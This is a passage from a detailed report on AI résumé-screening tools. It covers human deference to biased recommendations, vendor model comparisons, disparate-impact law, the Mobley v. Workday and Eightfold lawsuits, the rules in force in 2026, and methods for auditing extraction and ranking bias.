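An outside developer read 60 of the interview transcripts, agreed with the AI on 96% of 180 ratings, and was stricter wherever they disagreed. This is good evidence that the AI read the transcripts correctly. It's weaker evidence that the applicants lacked the skills, because someone who freezes in a 40-minute interview with a machine leaves the same transcript as someone who has never written JavaScript.

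The study provides little evidence on fairness. It doesn't report pass rates by race, and men and women differed little in overstating their skills. Women were one to two percentage points more likely than men to abandon the interview. The applicants who gained most from ranking by interview instead of by résumé were younger and averaged 2.7 years of experience, compared with 5.6 for those who lost most, so an older applicant with a long record could do worse under this design. Only a quarter of invited applicants finished the interview, and recruiters in practice ignored those who didn't. Aka and colleagues calculate that applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour the recruiters saved.

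### Does a person's final decision correct the model?

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Human review could mean anything from reading every résumé to rejecting applicants from a list the software has already sorted.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether human review removes bias. They recruited paid participants in the United States through Prolific and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the team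 dropped any decision that selected him. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student association, signalled race.

Each participant made one choice without AI, then three with recommendations that the researchers had made up. Some favoured neither group, some favoured one group about as strongly as real language models had in a simulation, and the most extreme included only candidates from one group.

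Participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, so every choice had a majority of one group. If 75% of choices have a White majority, White men fill 1.75 of the three places on average. Employers would then interview each White candidate 87.5% of the time and each of the others 62.5% of the time, an impact ratio of 0.71. The table applies this calculation to the study's results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

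| Recommendations | Share favouring White men | Choices with a White majority | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 0.98 |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75.0% | 0.71 |
| Extremely pro-White | 100% | 90.4% | 0.58 |
| Moderately against White men | 26% | 25.0% | 0.71 |
| Extremely against White men | 0% | 9.3% | 0.57 |

When the software was moderately biased, participants' choices matched its bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted only extreme bias, and only slightly. Recommendations shifted their choices in much the same way for low-status jobs such as housekeeper and usher, although a few of the differences from choices made without AI could be due to chance.

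Even participants who called the software's recommendations poor moved a long way towards them when the software favoured only non-White men for high-status jobs. Selection of candidates who went against the stereotype seemed to rise by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

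The experiment probably overstates how readily a professional would follow the software. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and in 15% of the original tasks they picked the unqualified man. More importantly, the four other candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up nothing by following a recommendation. A recruiter with a clear reason to prefer someone might well overrule the software. But many real applicants are nearly tied, and in those cases the experiment suggests that having a person make the final decision does not remove the model's preference.

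Participants who chose without software showed no racial preference, unlike the employers in the field experiments. They may have been fairer because they knew researchers were watching, or because they took more care than a busy recruiter would. Since they had no bias to correct, the experiment could show biased recommendations making fair people less fair, but it could not test whether neutral recommendations make biased people fairer.

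Better software may make the problem worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a formal model to argue that recruiters have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a recruiter with an excellent tool could do worse than one with a mediocre tool. Recruiters who intervene can also make worse choices than the software. Aka and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hoffman and colleagues in which managers who overrode job test scores hired people who stayed for less time than those the test would have chosen. An employer therefore needs reviewers who overrule the software in the right cases, and counting how often they overrule it won't show whether they do.

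*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings and written by the researchers who ran the résumé experiment, argues that rules requiring a person in the loop fall short. Part of the difficulty is that a reviewer sees one vacancy at a time. A list with two White men at the top is unremarkable, and the pattern appears only when someone adds up hundreds of lists.

### One vendor's model against language models

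*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares the hiring software company Eightfold's own matching model with nine general language models. All of the researchers work for Eightfold. They used about 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. Eightfold's parser removed names and contact details and turned each résumé into structured text with a list of skills. Each model then rated how well the candidate suited the job.

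The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one. To measure fairness, they counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median, and reported the lowest impact ratio of any group. The table shows results for Eightfold's Match Score and five of the language models.

| Model | AUC | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
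|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score did best on everything except gender, where GPT-4o and o3-mini were more even. Eightfold sells Match Score, and several choices in the test favour it. The test counted candidates as "successful" if an employer had invited them to an on-site interview, made them an offer or hired them. The AUC therefore measures agreement with past employers, which Castleman and colleagues consider a poor standard. Match Score had also learned from earlier hiring data, while the language models got no examples. If the recruiters saw Match Score's rating when they made their choices, and followed it as readily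 as the participants in the Prolific experiment followed theirs, it would partly be predicting decisions it had influenced.

GPT-4o's race ratio of 0.774 compares its selection rates for Native American candidates (59.3%) and Asian candidates (76.6%). The ratio between Black and White candidates was 0.96. The median is a very lenient cut-off, which let through between 46% and 77% of each racial group across the three models for which the paper gives rates. A ratio measured at the median may not hold at a firm that rejects 95% of applicants on their résumés. With real applicants, a low ratio doesn't by itself prove unequal treatment. Because every model read the output of the same parser, the test couldn't show whether that parser finds fewer skills in some groups' résumés.

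The language models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and employers now have much stronger ones. Even an updated test would not compare the models with recruiters. An employer could make that comparison on its own vacancies by having recruiters choose a shortlist before they see the software's, as participants in the Prolific experiment did in their first task. It could then compare the two lists' selection rates by group and interview some people from each list without telling the interviewers which list they came from.

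## What do courts, regulators and bias audits ask of these tools?

American discrimination law and New York City's bias audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Neither requires anyone to check whether the software read a résumé correctly. Rules that let applicants see and correct their data are more likely to expose extraction errors, but in American hiring those rules are new or in dispute.

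### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

A hiring practice has a disparate impact when it applies the same rule to everyone but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended that. Under the test in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a plaintiff has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice and show that it caused the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice measures something the job requires. An employer would find it hard to defend a filter this way if it rejected people because it misread their résumés, so an extraction error could matter in court even though plaintiffs don't have to prove one.

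The four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, is a rule of thumb for the first step that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If software shortlists 60 of 200 men (30%) and 45 of 200 women (22.5%), the impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75, so the tool fails the rule.

The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups, where one person can change the result. If the software shortlists 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.67, but shortlisting one more woman would raise it to 0.83. With very large groups, a real difference can still pass. ADP's ratio of 0.974 for women passes easily, but if half of its 48,000 test résumés came from women, the gap of 2.2 percentage points between men's and women's rates is about six times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. Courts therefore commonly consider statistical significance as well.

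A ratio above 0.8 can also hide many wrong rejections. Suppose a tool misses more skills in résumés by second-language writers and produces these results:

| | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 140 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 80 | 70 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 10 | 6 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 38% |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 20% | 50% |

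The impact ratio is 38 ÷ 45 = 0.84, which passes, although the tool rejects half of the qualified second-language writers. It passes only because more of that group were qualified to begin with. A tool that chose applicants at random would have an expected ratio of 1.

Combining results across vacancies can also hide disparities between groups. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, mentions Stanford research in which a tool could pass an audit in aggregate while systematically screening out some groups. Suppose a tool shortlists 40% of White and 20% of Black applicants for one vacancy, and 20% and 38% for another. If both vacancies draw the same number of applicants from each group, the combined rates are 30% and 29%, a ratio of 0.97, even though Black applicants for the first vacancy were half as likely to be shortlisted as White applicants.

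### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test of these rules is a case about software that extracts and matches skills. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its software and been rejected every time. Some rejections arrived within an hour of applying or outside business hours, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

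A hundred rejections are stronger evidence of discrimination if the applicant had a good chance of an offer each time. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Someone with that average chance each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of 100 straight rejections, compared with 13% for someone with a 2% chance of an offer each time. At this stage, Mobley had to show only that discrimination was plausible.

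Mobley sued Workday, a software vendor, under federal laws that mainly bind employers, though he hadn't applied to work there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't support treating Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent. In July 2024 she dismissed the employment agency theory and the claims of intentional discrimination from an amended complaint, but let it go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that a vendor can be liable as an employer if its customers hand over work that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates.

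She also set a limit, repeated in the 2025 order, that a vendor isn't liable if its software only applies criteria the employer chose, because such software is no different from a spreadsheet that an employer sorts by age. A plain search for the employer's own keywords would therefore probably be safe for the vendor. A model that itself determines which phrases in a résumé count as skills looks much more like a participant in the hiring decision.

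In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed for now as a nationwide collective action, which people have to opt into. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". She defined that as either an automatic rejection or a result from Workday's AI that reached the employer and fell short of a recommendation. She did not decide exactly which results fall short, including whether every score below "strong" does.

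Workday told the court that its Candidate Skills Match feature uses AI to extract the skills it compares. Workday's help page *Candidate Skills Match* says the feature shows "Low" or "Unable to Score" if a document isn't in English, has too little skills data or is in an unsupported format. "Low" can therefore mean a poor match or a résumé that the software couldn't use. The 2025 order gives a "low" score as an example of a denied recommendation, so some people in the collective may be there because the software failed to read their résumés.

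In July 2025 the court added applicants whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored. According to Workday's release notes, HiredScore also identifies skills in job descriptions and applications and now maps them to the same skill list. An error in that list could therefore affect both products.

In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the data was privileged because Workday's attorneys had curated it. Workday says it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups, but the plaintiffs can't check that claim against this data.

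On 22 June Lin refused to dismiss most of the latest complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe what she decided:

- Claims under California's employment discrimination law can proceed even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters.
- Under that law Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are.
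- One plaintiff can argue that the software used signs such as medical leave as a proxy for disability. HR Dive reports that she has asthma and survived cancer.
- A new claim about discrimination against Asian Americans fell because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

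In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class action, which includes people automatically unless they opt out. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most members of the collective, and that each employer switches the features on, configures them and decides whom to reject. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

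Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from the nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a fair point about causation but weak statistical evidence, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Going by these figures, only about one in five of these employers used the features, far fewer than the "virtually all" large companies that Gao and colleagues describe.

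Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far no court has found that Workday's tools disadvantage any group, or that Workday in fact acted as its customers' agent. Even if the plaintiffs win completely, the court might not examine extraction accuracy, because their case is about outcomes by group. Someone whose résumé was misread for a reason unconnected to a protected group, such as a two-column template, would have no claim of this kind.

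### Eightfold and the right to see a profile

A second lawsuit bears more directly on misread résumés. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, the maker of Match Score, in California. They argue that its assessments of applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 federal law that covers credit files and background checks. Eightfold disputes the claims.

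If the Act applies, an employer must tell applicants that it will obtain a report, and must get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy. The applicant can then dispute an error, and the company that produced the report must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever it can't verify.

These duties would help Dana more than any audit of selection rates, because she would see that the software had found no experience with invoices and could point to the line in her résumé. One argument for treating a match score like a credit report is that both are assessments by an outside company that affect someone's livelihood. But a vendor can argue that it only processes what the applicant and the employer supplied, on the employer's behalf. The duties may well apply to some products and not others, depending on whether the vendor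 adds data from elsewhere.

### The rules in December 2026

Federal agencies have pulled back from this area. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, supported Mobley in 2024, but the AI guidance it cited was later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, expected more state and private cases as a result. The statutes haven't changed, so private plaintiffs can still sue.

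New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known audit requirement. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace a hiring decision must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. For tools that give scores, the ratios compare the share of each group that scores above the median, the lenient cut-off that Eightfold's researchers also used in their comparison.

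The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply. It also doesn't cover age or disability, two of the grounds in Mobley's case.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement has been weak. In a December 2025 audit of enforcement, the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's consumer agency had found one problem.

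**The European Union.** The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Forster and colleagues list providers' duties as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in March 2026 the European Parliament and the member states both backed 2 December 2027 as the new start date for recruitment tools. That is the date to plan around, subject to the final amending text. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and Forster and colleagues write that they were still not fully available in July 2026.

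The accuracy duty comes closest to addressing whether software reads résumés correctly, because providers have to declare the software's accuracy and how they measured it. The declaration could still be uninformative unless the regulator also asks for the matching rule behind the score and the type and language of the documents tested.

**American states.** California has two sets of rules. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have let people correct wrong data and appeal to a human reviewer, but lawmakers postponed it and in 2026 passed a different statute on automated decision-making technology. The table omits Colorado and shows the main requirements elsewhere.

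| Rule | What it requires | Could it reveal a misread résumé? |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights rules, since October 2025 | No discriminatory effect; four years of records | Only if somebody examines the records |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Notice before use; an explanation on request where software largely replaces human judgement | Yes, if the explanation lists the skills found |
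| Illinois, since January 2026 | No discriminatory effect; notice that the employer uses AI | No |
| Connecticut, since October 2026 | Employers can't use AI as a defence against discrimination claims | No |
| New York City | Yearly audit of impact ratios | No |

Some applicants already have further rights under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data a company holds about them and have errors corrected, and California's privacy law gives similar rights to applicants at larger companies. But applicants have to ask, and few would think to ask which skills software extracted from their résumé.

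### A counterfactual test of an applicant tracking system

Auditors can also test the software directly with a paired-résumé audit. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, propose an automated way to do this. Most of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They demonstrated the method on five jobs, 100 candidates and ten treatments:

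1. A language model wrote résumés that showed no name, age or other sign of identity. Some matched the job and some deliberately didn't.
2. The model produced nine altered versions of each résumé. These varied gender and the origin of the name, age, distance from the job, languages and disability.
3. Another model sorted each résumé into fields such as role, skills and education. An encoder then compared it with the job description by cosine similarity.
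4. The software ranked the 100 candidates separately for each job and treatment, and compared each ranking with the one for the neutral baseline.

Of the 90 checks, 86 passed and four were borderline. The table gives four of the nine measures, with the range of each across the altered versions.

| Measure | Result | Tolerance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | +0.001 to +0.007 | Up to 0.02 | All passed |
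| Share of the top ten that stayed there | 84% to 92% | At least 80% | All passed |
| Average change in rank | 4.3 to 5.3 places | Up to 5 places | One borderline |
| Ranking quality | 0.78 to 0.84 | At least 0.80 | Two borderline, and the baseline |

nDCG measures ranking quality here. It gives more credit for suitable candidates near the top of the list and reaches 1 when they all come first. The baseline's score of 0.786 led to one of the four warnings. That warning was not about any group but about matching validity, which an audit of selection rates would not have tested.

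The borderline result on rank came from the version that signalled an older woman with a disability. It shows that tiny changes in score can move people several places when candidates' scores are close together. It doesn't show that the software was biased against older women with disabilities, because this version also had the largest average rise in score. Across the five jobs, each alteration replaced four to eight of the 50 people on the shortlists.

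Yashwant and colleagues present these figures to illustrate the method. They ran it once and recommend repeated trials before anyone relies on the results. The design also misses some things that repeated trials wouldn't catch.

The most serious limitation is that the study ranks each treatment separately. Disabled candidates compete only with other disabled candidates, so an equal penalty for all of them leaves their order unchanged. Every list has ten shortlist places for 100 people, which fixes the selection rate at 10%. The study's "impact ratio" is therefore the share of the baseline's top ten who stay, and doesn't compare how often the tool selects each group. A tool that took 0.01 off every disabled candidate's score would pass both the score test and the shortlist test. In a real vacancy, where everyone is on one list, that deduction could easily move each of them down several places.

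The study's results also can't be attributed to a single characteristic, because every altered version changes at least two. The study checks that the alterations preserved people's qualifications by using the same difference in scores that it uses to look for bias, so the results can't separate a change in qualifications from a biased ranking. The answers about who suited each job followed a preset pattern instead of a recruiter's judgement. A language model extracts the skills in step 3, but none of the nine measures covers the accuracy of that extraction.

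### What a fuller audit would check

Ranking all the versions together would remove the audit's biggest limitation with almost no extra work. An auditor could also save the skill list from step 3 for every version and compare it with the baseline's list to see whether a change in rank began with extraction.

Two further tests need more preparation. One compares recall between groups. The other uses pairs in which one candidate is known to be better, as Castleman and colleagues did, and checks whether the tool still prefers that candidate when the groups are swapped.

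A simpler check is to count how often each group's applications end in "Unable to Score" or a similar label, and how many "Low" scores are based on a nearly empty skill list. An audit that includes only people with a score could leave out the applicants whom the software served worst, those whose résumés it could not read.

Applicants who can edit the extracted skill list, as Microsoft allows, can find errors that no auditor would. Forster and colleagues add that an assessment should test whether the system accepts corrections, since an edit has no effect unless it reaches the matching step. Each correction is also evidence of a missed skill, so an employer could compare correction rates between groups. That comparison could mislead, though, because people reluctant to claim a skill on a résumé may be just as reluctant to add it afterwards.

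Applicants may add skills they don't have. The interviews on micro1 suggest that some already do this on their résumés. An employer could limit the problem by asking applicants to point to the line in their résumé that shows the skill or to describe where they used it, and by letting the recruiter see which skills they added.

If Dana made one correction to the list, linking "process invoices" to her line about supplier invoices, she would match four of the five requirements and pass a filter set at 80%. A right to correct the list would help her only if she could see it before the employer applied the filter.
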